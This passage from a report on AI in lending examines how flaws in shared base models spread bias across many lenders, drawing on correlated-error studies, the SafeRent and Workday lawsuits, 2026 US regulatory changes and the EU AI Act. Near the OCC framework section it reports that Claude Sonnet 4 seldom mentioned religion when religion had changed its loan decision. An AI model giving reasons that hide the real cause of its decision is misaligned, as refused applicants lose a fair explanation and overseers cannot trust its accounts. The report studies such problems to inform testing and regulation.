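The lender could instead keep P and correct its output. Samad and colleagues note that such corrections avoid the cost of retraining and work even on models the user cannot inspect. But they are limited by the information in the original output, and making the groups' results more equal may lower accuracy or treat similar individuals less consistently. A US lender could not safely use one common method, which sets a different cut-off for each group, because it would decide applications partly by race or sex.

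The lender cannot separate the 80 delivery drivers who would repay from the 20 who would default by adjusting the label "unstable". It could accept everyone with that label whose file is otherwise sound, and bear the cost of the 20 defaults. Or it could add information that P did not supply, such as payroll records, but it would have to pay for them, and some applicants might be unable or unwilling to provide them.

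A correction can also cause errors when the supplier improves the model. If P understates a certain kind of income by 10%, the lender can divide the figure by 0.9. If an update then fixes the error, dividing by 0.9 overstates that income by 11% until the lender removes the correction.

Neither solution repairs P itself. A lender that replaces or corrects P in its credit score may still use it to answer customers' questions or to decide whom to call about missed payments. If the lender never finds out that P caused the gap, it has no particular reason to check those other uses.

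## When many firms use the same supplier's model

A lender that replaces or corrects a flawed base model changes only its own decisions. Other lenders may keep using the model, and they may all reject the same applicants even if each passes its own fairness tests. But sharing a model can also make its flaws easier to find, because an effect too small to detect in one lender's data may be clear in the combined data of twenty lenders.

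### People whom every lender refuses

If five lenders each approve 60% of a comparison group and 50% of a protected group, each has an AIR of 0.83, just above the four-fifths threshold. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse an applicant is about 1% in the comparison group and 3% in the protected group. If they always make the same decision, those chances rise to 40% and 50%, because an applicant refused by one lender is refused by all of them.

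| Lenders' decisions | Refused by all five, comparison group | Refused by all five, protected group | AIR at each lender | AIR for at least one approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.0% | 3.1% | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Identical | 40% | 50% | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Real lenders fall somewhere in between, because they have different rules, data and cut-offs. But even a small overlap can matter. Suppose a shared base model misreads the documents of 5% of the protected group, so that every lender refuses those people, and the lenders decide independently about everyone else. To approve 50% of the group overall, each lender must approve 52.6% of the rest. The share of the group that all five refuse is then

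0.05 + 0.95 × 0.474⁵ = 0.073

or 7.3%, more than double the 3.1% for independent decisions. Each lender's AIR is still 0.83.

A regulator could measure the overlap by sending the same test files to all five lenders and counting the files that every lender refuses. A single lender could make a rough estimate of it by running its refused applications through rival base models, but it would not know the other lenders' prompts or cut-offs.

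### Is a shared model always worse?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a group of firms can make worse decisions overall by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate for any one firm than what that firm used before. This can happen without any sudden shock.

Separate assessments give people a second chance. If all lenders share a model that wrongly refuses 10% of applicants who would repay, those people cannot borrow anywhere. If five lenders use separate models that each wrongly refuse 15%, but the models' errors are independent, all five would refuse fewer than one in 10,000 applicants who would repay.

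In lending, however, people who would default also get more chances to borrow. If the shared model approves 20% of them and each separate model approves 30%, 83% could get a loan from at least one of the five lenders using separate models. Greater variety therefore helps good borrowers but also leads to more bad loans, and a regulator who wanted lenders to use different models would have to weigh these two effects.

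In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues tested whether decision-makers who share components produce more uniform outcomes. On standard fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more uniform. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups, so comparing group averages would understate it. Sharing a base model had mixed effects that depended significantly on how the user adapted it. In 2023, Toups and colleagues also found uniform outcomes among machine-learning systems already in use.

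Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a single system need not be worse than many. A supplier could combine several algorithms into one that does at least as well as the separate algorithms, and often better. But combining algorithms helps much less if they all make the same mistakes.

### Correlated errors among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

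Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A lender that switched from one supplier to the other would have received nearly all the same wrong answers on those questions.

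Those were general-knowledge questions, but the researchers also had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs. They then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the employers had used the same model, 75% would have got none. Some of the 20% may have been rejected correctly because their résumés were a poor fit for the job.

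A second simulation was more favourable to shared models. Each employer had one post to fill, and applicants who found jobs tended to get employers they liked better when all the employers used the same model. The most sought-after applicants received several offers and chose among them, while employers who lost out moved down their lists. Borrowers with several offers could likewise choose the cheapest, but a lender has no fixed number of loans to make and can refuse everyone below its cut-off, so people whom every lender refuses may not benefit.

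Many of the models Kim and colleagues tested are now old. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten newer open-weight models, each from a different developer. They showed each model a job vacancy and two candidates and asked which to invite for interview, varying one candidate's name and graduation year to signal race, sex and age. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. If the models' preferences were independent coin tosses, about 1% of candidates would be excluded.

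The researchers tested each model before and after post-training, which follows pretraining and includes instruction tuning. The share of excluded candidates rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the extra agreement probably came from the models getting better at matching qualifications to jobs, which is not a flaw. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older candidates. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones, although the experiment gave both groups the same qualifications.

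Swapping base models may not reveal a flaw that most of them share, as with the misreading of foreign names. Bone and colleagues argue that individual firms will struggle even to identify the problem, and that regulators should use standard audits to compare firms' biases.

### Combining many firms' tests

Suppose a base model's flaw lowers the approval rate of a protected group from 60% to 57%, while the comparison group's stays at 60%. With n applicants in each group, the standard error of the gap is

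√(0.60 × 0.40 / n + 0.57 × 0.43 / n)

A lender with 500 applicants in each group has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, slightly more than the gap, so it has only about a 16% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Pooled data from twenty such lenders would cover 10,000 applicants in each group, cutting the standard error to 0.7 points and raising the chance to 99%. Pooling data from nine lenders would be enough for a chance of about 80%.

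The same applies to paired tests. The combined results of ten lenders that each tested 600 applications could be about as precise as those of the mortgage experiment with names, which used 6,000.

Adding up approvals across lenders can create a gap that no single lender has. For example, suppose one lender approves 80% of all applicants and receives 900 applications from the comparison group and 100 from the protected group. Another approves 40% and receives 100 applications from the comparison group and 900 from the protected group. Each lender approves both groups at the same rate, but together they approve 76% of the comparison group and 44% of the protected group, an AIR of 0.58. The tester should calculate the gap at each lender, then average the gaps.

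Averaging the gaps across lenders can also hide a flaw, because the gaps may cancel out if lenders' prompts push the bias in different directions, as the loan officer's race did in Cook and Kazinnik's experiment. The tester should therefore report how much the gaps differ as well as their average.

If the gap appears at all twenty lenders, the base model may be the cause, but so may differences in applicants' incomes. Paired tests rule out the income explanation. It also helps to compare each lender's results before and after it adopted the model. If lenders adopted it at different times and a gap appears at each one just after the switch, a change in the economy is a less likely explanation.

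Even a clear result may not lead to a repair. A drop in the approval rate from 60% to 57% gives an AIR of 0.95, which would pass both the 0.80 and 0.90 thresholds. The twenty lenders would know that the model was harming about 300 of the 10,000 applicants in the protected group, but each would have passed its own test.

### Who has the data

A company that sells a finished score is often best placed to run such a test, because it sees the applications made to all its customers. The tenant-screening company SafeRent had records of such applications. Its *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) required it to export contact details for people across Massachusetts whose scores had led it to recommend refusal or acceptance with conditions. But to claim a payment, applicants had to state their race themselves and confirm that they held a housing voucher. So a supplier may have records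 of thousands of decisions and still need to estimate race before it can compare groups.

A base model's supplier usually knows less about the outcome. It may see the prompts and answers if its contracts allow, but it doesn't normally learn whether the lender approved the loan or the borrower repaid. If lenders run downloadable weights on their own computers, the supplier doesn't see the prompts or answers either.

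Regulators could ask lenders for the missing information. US mortgage lenders already report their decisions and applicants' race, but not whether a language model read the documents. Lenders could also send results to an independent auditor, though they might hesitate to create evidence that someone could use against them in court.

### The case against SafeRent

Two American lawsuits have tested whether a supplier can be liable for discrimination when its customers make the final decisions. One concerns rental housing and the other jobs, so neither settles what lending law requires.

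SafeRent sells landlords a score from 200 to 800 that is meant to predict how a tenant will perform. In 2022 Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, two Black women with housing vouchers, sued the company under the Fair Housing Act and Massachusetts law after landlords refused to rent to them. They alleged that the score relied heavily on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, and did not account for the vouchers. Louis's voucher covered about 69% of her rent. According to the complaint, the median credit score was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. If the allegations were right, SafeRent's score carried over a racial gap that was already in the credit data.

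SafeRent argued that the Act did not apply to it because landlords made the decisions. Judge Kelley disagreed in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023). The Act prohibits making housing unavailable because of race and does not limit liability to those who make the final decision. The plaintiffs had also plausibly alleged that SafeRent effectively controlled the outcome. Landlords chose the minimum score, but they could not change the formula and did not know how it weighed each factor. The company managing the building where Louis applied told her it could not override the result. Kelley was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to accept these allegations as true.

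SafeRent settled without admitting liability, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts ended the case against it that November with its *Final Approval Order* (2024). The company agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, including up to $1.1 million for the plaintiffs' lawyers. For five years, it must generally withhold its score for applicants with vouchers unless the National Fair Housing Alliance, or another organisation both sides accept, has found the score valid for them.

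SafeRent can still give landlords another company's credit score for these applicants, as long as it names the source. The settlement changed SafeRent's product but not the underlying credit scores, and the plaintiffs had not sued the companies that produce those scores.

### Who caused the refusal?

SafeRent, then called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, won a similar case. It sold landlords a tool called CrimSAFE that searched for criminal records. A landlord refused Mikhail Arroyo, a disabled man, after the tool reported a pending shoplifting charge. The landlord had chosen which offences the tool should report and how far back it should look, and could still accept an applicant with a record.

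In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed with the plaintiffs that the Fair Housing Act does not exclude particular types of defendant. But the court held that CoreLogic was not liable under the Act because it had not caused the refusal.

The two rulings are hard to compare because the products were different and the CoreLogic ruling followed a ten-day trial, while Kelley ruled before the parties had presented evidence. But both suggest that a supplier's liability may depend on how much control its customer has. A lender that buys a finished score resembles SafeRent's customers, who could not change the formula, while one that writes its own prompt and sets its own cut-off is closer to the CrimSAFE landlord. The more a lender adapts a base model, the easier it may be for the supplier to argue that the lender caused the result.

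But a customer can have formal control and still know little about the decision. Arroyo's landlord said it did not know the exact details of each refusal because it trusted CoreLogic's reports.

### The case against Workday

US employment discrimination laws cover employers' agents as well as employers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants argue that Workday became an agent of employers that handed part of their hiring process to its screening software. Judge Rita Lin allowed this theory to proceed in July 2024. In May 2025 she provisionally approved an age discrimination collective action, which people who believe the software screened them can choose to join. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that she also refused to dismiss claims under California law, because Workday is headquartered there.

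More than 15,000 people had joined the collective action by November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On 10 November, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the collective action and to reject wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated.

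Workday says that employers make the decisions and that whether it acted as their agent would have to be judged separately for each job. It also says that two companies built the three disputed features, using different training data, and that each customer chooses whether and how to use them. If so, "Workday's AI" is several systems with different settings, and a test of their combined results might not reveal which one was at fault.

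The case could in principle provide a large pooled test. Of the employers to which the plaintiffs applied, 112 had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not. Workday points out that applicants reported rejection or silence from both groups. But this is weak evidence about discrimination, because if one group interviewed 5% of older applicants and the other 4%, almost every applicant would still report rejection or silence from both. A proper comparison would use interview rates by age, before and after each employer switched on the feature. According to Workday, however, the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include ages, and their expert did not analyse age or give an opinion on causation.

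Crosman (2026) reports in *The risks of the Workday AI lawsuit for banks* that scores of US banks use Workday's software. The lawsuit therefore affects banks as employers, but it will not settle who is responsible for their credit models.

### What this means for suppliers of credit models

A borrower could cite SafeRent in a claim against the supplier of a mortgage score, because the Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages. But SafeRent involved the Act's rules on renting and selling homes. A separate section covers home loans and applies to firms whose business includes such transactions. The borrower would have to show that the supplier is such a firm and, at least in the Second Circuit, that it caused the lender's refusal.

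A claim over a car loan or credit card would be harder. ECOA applies mainly to creditors, so a court would have to decide whether a supplier was involved enough in the credit decision to count as one. The Workday case would be only an analogy, because it rests on employment statutes that cover agents. Whether federal examiners can supervise a supplier is a separate question from whether a borrower can sue it. By contrast, the EU's highest court has held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

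The courts in SafeRent and Workday have not decided whether the maker of a base model is liable when another company builds a discriminatory product on it. Suppose a vendor uses a language model to turn bank statements into a credit score and sells the score to lenders. A borrower could argue that the vendor could not change the base model, just as SafeRent's landlords could not change its formula. The base model's maker could reply that it did not design a credit score, choose the prompt or know about the borrower's application. To answer that, the borrower would need evidence that the flaw was inherited, such as a comparison with the same product built on a rival model. The vendor could make that comparison, but the borrower might have to sue the vendor to see the results.

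## What US regulators required of lenders in 2026

Many of the people Black and colleagues interviewed said that lenders test their credit models mainly because they fear regulators. Few lenders are motivated by the chance that a borrower might sue the supplier. In 2026, federal regulators gave lenders less reason to fear them. Lenders still have reasons to test, but these now depend much more on the type of loan and the state where the borrower lives.

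### The position before 2026

ECOA prohibits discrimination but does not mention disparate impact. The Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote the regulations under the Act, added the idea in 1977 in a footnote to Regulation B, stating that Congress had intended an "effects test" like the one in *Griggs*. The official commentary later added that lenders could defend a practice by showing a business need, unless a less discriminatory alternative could meet it. This limit gave the LDA search its legal basis. The CFPB took over the regulation in 2011 and kept the wording.

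Regulation B never specified how lenders should test a model or how often, so much depended on examiners. In January 2025 the CFPB reported that its examiners had used open-source software to build alternatives to some credit card lenders' scoring models. Some of the alternatives appeared to reduce disparities while predicting about as well. The examiners told the lenders to set up a process for considering such models.

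Bank regulators also had guidance on checking whether models work as intended. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, advised banks to have each model validated, meaning checked by people independent and expert enough to challenge its developers. A bank that bought a model was supposed to get evidence from the vendor of how it was built and tested. This gave banks a reason to ask vendors for documents, although the guidance did not set a fairness standard.

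### New guidance on models, without generative AI

On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk management. The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It contains no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice, according to a footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

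The agencies' advice on vendors would be quite suitable for a lender that uses a base model. They acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods, but still advise the bank to learn what it can about the model's design and development data. The bank should compare the model's outputs with real outcomes, keep monitoring it, and justify any changes it makes to fit the model to its own business. If a model's theory is hard to examine, the bank can compare the model with others, as a lender does when it swaps in a rival base model.

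The agencies left generative and agentic AI, which includes GPT, Claude and Gemini, out of the guidance because they consider it "novel and rapidly evolving". As a result, the guidance can cover only part of a lending system. For example, a language model might read bank statements and label each income as steady or unsteady, and a logistic regression might use that label to predict default. The guidance covers the regression but not the language model. Someone validating the regression should check the quality of its inputs, and might find that the labels are wrong for one group, but the guidance does not call for a separate validation of the language model. TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables, probably falls within the guidance, because the guidance covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

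For the excluded systems, the Federal Reserve refers banks to their own risk management practices. In April the agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

Even a model covered by the guidance can pass validation while treating groups differently. The guidance does not mention discrimination, and it defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, whereas the 2011 version referred to adverse consequences in general. In the earlier example of the misread foreign deposits, the flaw caused a lender to refuse 15 creditworthy applicants. If each loan would have earned $250, the lender lost $3,750, which is too little to pose a serious financial risk to a bank with $30 billion in assets.

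The guidance advises banks to consider risks that several models share, such as reliance on the same data. A bank that uses one base model for several tasks faces this kind of risk, but because the base model is generative, the bank can apply the advice only by analogy.

### The CFPB removes the effects test

On 22 April the CFPB published a rule, effective 21 July, that replaced the effects test in Regulation B with a statement that ECOA does not provide for such a test. Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to help or harm people on that basis. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces ECOA against many lenders that are not banks, ended its disparate-impact enforcement in August.

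The CFPB acted after an April 2025 executive order directed agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it without changes.

The legal argument in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) is based on statutory wording. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a discrimination statute covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions, not just the actor's mindset, and if this reading fits the statute's purpose. The employment statute in *Griggs* bars practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA has no such phrase and forbids lenders to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and other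 characteristics. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), most of the justices agreed that a similarly direct ban on age discrimination at work did not cover disparate impact.

Opponents reply that "on the basis of" refers to effects, because the Court used the phrase in *Griggs* only a few years before Congress wrote ECOA. This is not very persuasive because, as the CFPB points out, the Court used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably in *Griggs*. Opponents also note that courts must consider whether an ECOA violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which implies that some violations are unintentional. But a lender can violate ECOA unintentionally in other ways, such as by sending a refusal notice late.

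The opponents have a better argument, based on the section of the Fair Housing Act that covers home loans. That section forbids firms to "discriminate" because of race and, like ECOA, contains no language about effects. The Supreme Court nevertheless held in *Inclusive Communities* that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB answers that the Court gave little explanation and relied on a 1979 case, *Harris*, about a statute in which a closely connected phrase did refer to results. The Fair Housing Act has a neighbouring section that refers to results, and ECOA does not. The difference is real, but the CFPB's reading gives very similar words one meaning for a mortgage and another for a car loan.

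The two sides also disagree about the legislative history. A 1976 Senate report said courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and named *Griggs* as a guide. Supporters of the rule object that a committee report is not law and that this one appeared two years after Congress wrote the ban on discrimination. The timing objection is weak for race, because the 1974 Act covered only sex and marital status. Congress added race in 1976, when it re-enacted the whole statute.

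Opponents can also cite decades of practice. The Justice Department and the main financial regulators endorsed disparate-impact claims under ECOA in 1994, as NCLC notes, and Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit has held that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, and the courts for the Sixth and D.C. Circuits have assumed so without deciding. Supporters of the rule reply that the Ninth Circuit relied almost entirely on the legislative history, as the Board had.

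Judges will have to choose between these readings themselves. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended deference to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, so neither the CFPB's new reading nor the old one binds the courts. Opponents argue that the 1977 interpretation still deserves weight because the Board adopted it soon after Congress acted. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a guide to the rule by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the outcome as unclear.

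The CFPB also argues that lenders who fear disparate-impact claims may consider race when designing their policies, which ECOA is meant to prevent. Opponents complained that the proposal gave no examples of this. The concern is more plausible for a lender that penalizes racial disparity when training a model than for one that trains candidate models without demographic data and compares them afterwards.

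In May 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the rule. The complaint alleges that the rule conflicts with ECOA, that the CFPB skipped a required review of the effects on small businesses, and that its acting director had no authority to issue the rule. Relman Colfax, the firm that monitored Upstart, is among the plaintiffs' lawyers. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues.

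### Paired tests and intent

The intent requirement makes an inherited flaw harder to challenge. Suppose a base model refuses 13 of every 1,000 applicants with Black-sounding names whom it would have approved under white-sounding names. An applicant could argue that this is disparate treatment, because only the name differed. The lender would reply that nobody at the company chose the pattern or knew about it.

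The reply is less convincing if the lender has run a paired test, found the difference and kept using the system. A cautious lender might therefore decide it is safer not to test, which would leave the flaw in place.

Congress tried to reduce this problem in 1996 by giving lenders a privilege for certain voluntary self-tests. If the lender takes appropriate action to correct a likely violation, regulators and applicants generally cannot use the results against it. Regulation B limits the privilege to tests that create information the lender could not have derived from its loan files. A paired test with invented applications would probably qualify, but an AIR calculated from real applications would not, even though it can reveal disparities that a paired test misses.

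### Mortgages

The Fair Housing Act still gives mortgage lenders a reason to test for disparate impact. It covers loans to buy, build, repair or improve a home, and loans secured by one, such as home equity lines of credit. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation under the Act. Disparate-impact claims could still be brought after a repeal, because *Inclusive Communities* interpreted the Act itself rather than the regulation.

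The Fair Housing Act covers disability and family status, which ECOA does not, but it omits age, marital status and income from public assistance. At Upstart, the year of an applicant's last degree helped reveal age. If a similar input unintentionally raised mortgage rates for older borrowers, they would have no federal disparate-impact claim under the CFPB's reading of ECOA, and neither would people whose benefit payments a language model misclassified as unreliable income. Mortgage lenders that test only for race and sex were already neglecting these groups, and now have less legal reason to test for them.

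### State law

For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, disparate-impact claims now depend mainly on state law, unless the courts reject the CFPB's reading. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has at least one statute against credit discrimination, but not all these statutes clearly cover disparate impact. California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York have some of the strongest protections. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may break state law. New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which mortgage bankers are challenging. In May 2026, Maryland added protections against discriminatory effects to its housing law.

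States can enforce such laws against national banks, but they have less power to investigate national banks than other lenders. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), which arose from a New York inquiry into mortgage discrimination, the Supreme Court held that a state attorney general may sue a national bank under valid state law but may not demand its records as a supervisor would. A state may therefore need some evidence of a problem before it can see a national bank's test results. This limit did not apply to Earnest, which is not a national bank, and its settlement with Massachusetts requires it to test its models every year.

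A lender that uses one credit model nationwide will probably keep testing it to satisfy the strictest states. One commenter told the CFPB that the rule was unlikely to change how banks organise their fair lending work, since states and private parties could still bring claims. Industry groups asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance, which suggests the groups expected some testing to continue.

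But lenders may also test less thoroughly if nobody checks their work. Another law firm's summary, Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, notes that the OCC has removed disparate impact from its guidance and postponed upcoming fair lending examinations. A lender worried only about lawsuits might keep a simple drop-one search but abandon a costly comparison of base models if no examiner will ask to see it.

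### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

On 4 November the OCC partly filled the gap left by the April guidance with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. "Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI in general, including its future potential. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, and the uses it covers include credit decisions.

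The OCC's framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of super intelligence created no new requirements, and the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC plans regular updates as the technology changes.

The OCC suggests classifying each use of AI by its possible consequences, how much authority the system has and how closely people supervise it. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By this standard, a language model that approves loans should receive close scrutiny. An AI assistant that reads bank statements is harder to classify because it can't refuse anyone itself, but an underwriter may refuse an applicant because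 of its mistake.

Several of the framework's suggestions would help with inherited flaws. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may adapt their model checks to how fast a system changes, how much its answers vary, and whether it depends on a third party's continuously updated model. GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap grew by five percentage points in three months, a change that an annual validation could easily miss. Banks may also check whether their data are representative and track new data the system creates, including prompts and embeddings.

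Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. A lender following this suggestion would check results separately for applicants with foreign deposits or short credit histories instead of relying on one overall adverse impact ratio (AIR). The range, rigour, frequency and independence of the tests depend on how important the model's use is. The OCC counts vendor risk management, along with testing, documentation and internal audit, as part of the evidence that a bank's controls work.

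Because the wording is "may", a bank that does none of this has not broken a rule, though an examiner could still object if the result were unlawful or unsafe. The framework does not change the bank's legal obligations. The OCC acknowledges that opaque systems can make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a violation.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, objects that the framework leaves banks to decide how AI affects fair lending. It also argues that the OCC did not address the risk of AI refusing creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The CFPB's rule did not change lenders' duty under Regulation B to give refused applicants specific reasons. But it is hard to know whether the reason a language model gives is the true one. Claude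 Sonnet 4, for example, seldom mentioned religion when religion had changed its decision on a loan.

Better Markets also argues, with some justification, that the framework is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category and does not require banks to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept, yet Morrison Foerster lists setting such a limit among the things a bank's board may do. The distinction matters for inherited flaws because if a bank divides AI risk among its credit, compliance and technology teams, each may see only part of the harm that one base model causes.

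### Unfair practices as another basis for testing

Laws against unfair business practices also give lenders a reason to test, because a lender can violate them whether or not it acted with intent or harmed a protected group. Under the nearly identical definitions in the FTC Act and the federal consumer finance statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

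In the example where the base model labels every delivery driver's income "unstable", the lender refuses 80 drivers who would repay. Losing access to credit can be a substantial injury. The drivers cannot avoid it because they do not know how the model reads their statements. The lender would then have to identify a benefit that outweighs the harm, which would be difficult if a rival base model could tell steady earners from unsteady ones at the same cost. This last step is similar to a search for a less discriminatory alternative (LDA).

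However, unfairness law counts harm differently from an AIR. The invented lender's first alternative approved 46 more people in the protected group and 10 fewer in the comparison group. Both changes move the AIR towards equality, but under unfairness law an injury to those 10 would also count if they were creditworthy. Unfairness law is therefore better suited to a clear mistake, such as a misread document, than to a disparity that arises from accurate predictions.

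Federal regulators have had trouble using unfairness law against discrimination. In 2022 the CFPB told its examiners to treat discrimination as an unfair practice, but a federal court in Texas threw out the policy the next year because Congress had not clearly given the agency that power. The FTC Act does not let the FTC sue banks. The agencies that have just abandoned disparate impact are unlikely to use unfairness law to revive it. Such claims are more likely under state laws against unfair practices, many of which let consumers sue as well as the attorney general.

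### Which lenders still need to test

These federal rules prohibit certain conduct but do not require lenders to calculate an AIR, run a paired test or search for an alternative model. Lenders test to find out whether they are violating the rules. The type of loan determines which legal claims a lender could face.

| Type of loan | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages and other loans secured by a home | ECOA and Fair Housing Act | Fair Housing Act and some state laws |
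| Car loans, credit cards and most personal loans | ECOA | Some state laws; ECOA only if courts reject the CFPB's reading |

A mortgage lender therefore still has good reason to calculate approval gaps and look for alternatives. A car lender in a state without a disparate-impact law has much less reason to do so, although a paired test would still help it find differences that might count as disparate treatment. A large bank that validates its models under the April guidance mainly learns whether they predict accurately, and may not learn whether they disadvantage a group. The guidance does not cover the bank's language models.

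These rules apply less directly to the maker of a base model. The April guidance is advice to banks, and the OCC wrote its November framework for bank examiners. A bank can ask the maker for test results or include a right to them in its contract, but a small lender has little power to insist.

Federal regulators have some direct authority over suppliers. Under the Bank Service Company Act, they can examine certain services that a company performs for a bank, such as data processing. The consumer finance statute also prohibits unfair practices by firms that provide a material service to lenders, but it does not cover a firm merely because it sells a support service that businesses generally use. The maker of a model that hospitals, shops and schools also use could rely on that exception much more easily than a company that sells credit scores to lenders could.

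The FTC can also act against a maker that deceives its customers. In 2024 it brought a case against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias without adequate evidence. The maker of a base model would run the same risk if it promised lenders that the model was unbiased, but not if it made no claims about bias. Either way, it does not have to test how the model treats loan applicants.

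## How EU law divides duties between model makers and lenders

American lending law deals mainly with lenders, whereas the European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives separate duties to the maker of a general-purpose model, the firm that builds a credit-scoring system on it, and the lender that uses the system. The maker's main duties already apply. The EU has postponed most of the others until December 2027, and even then nobody will have to test the underlying general-purpose model for bias in lending.

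### What applies in December 2026

The Act distinguishes models from systems. According to the European Commission, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The "provider" of a system develops it and sells it or puts it into use under its own name, and a "deployer" uses it. A lender that buys a finished score from a vendor is therefore a deployer, while one that builds its own score on a base model is both provider and deployer. Fine-tuning rarely makes the lender the provider of the base model too, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original.

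Systems that assess a person's creditworthiness are "high-risk" under the Act, unless their purpose is to detect fraud. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for credit scoring to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Who has it | Starts |
|---|---|---|
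| Document the model and inform firms that build on it | Model maker | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Makers of the most powerful models | Same dates |
| Examine a credit-scoring system for bias and test its accuracy | Provider of the system | 2 December 2027 |
| Assess the effect on people's rights and monitor the system in use | Lender | 2 December 2027 |
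| Give the provider of a high-risk system information and access | Model maker and other suppliers | 2 December 2027 |

A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, but the standards are still late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers update.

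The high-risk rules will apply to a credit system that a lender starts using before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption is less useful for a system built on a base model, since the supplier may retire the version the lender uses. The Act does not settle whether replacing one version with the next is a significant change. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank paper, notes that the Commission's AI Office was preparing guidelines on modifications and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

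European lenders already have another reason to test, because EU directives ban indirect discrimination by race and sex in services, including credit. Indirect discrimination is the EU's version of disparate impact. A lender can justify a practice that has this effect only if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. An equally good model with a smaller gap between groups would be strong evidence that the lender's existing model is not necessary.

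### What the maker must document and pass on

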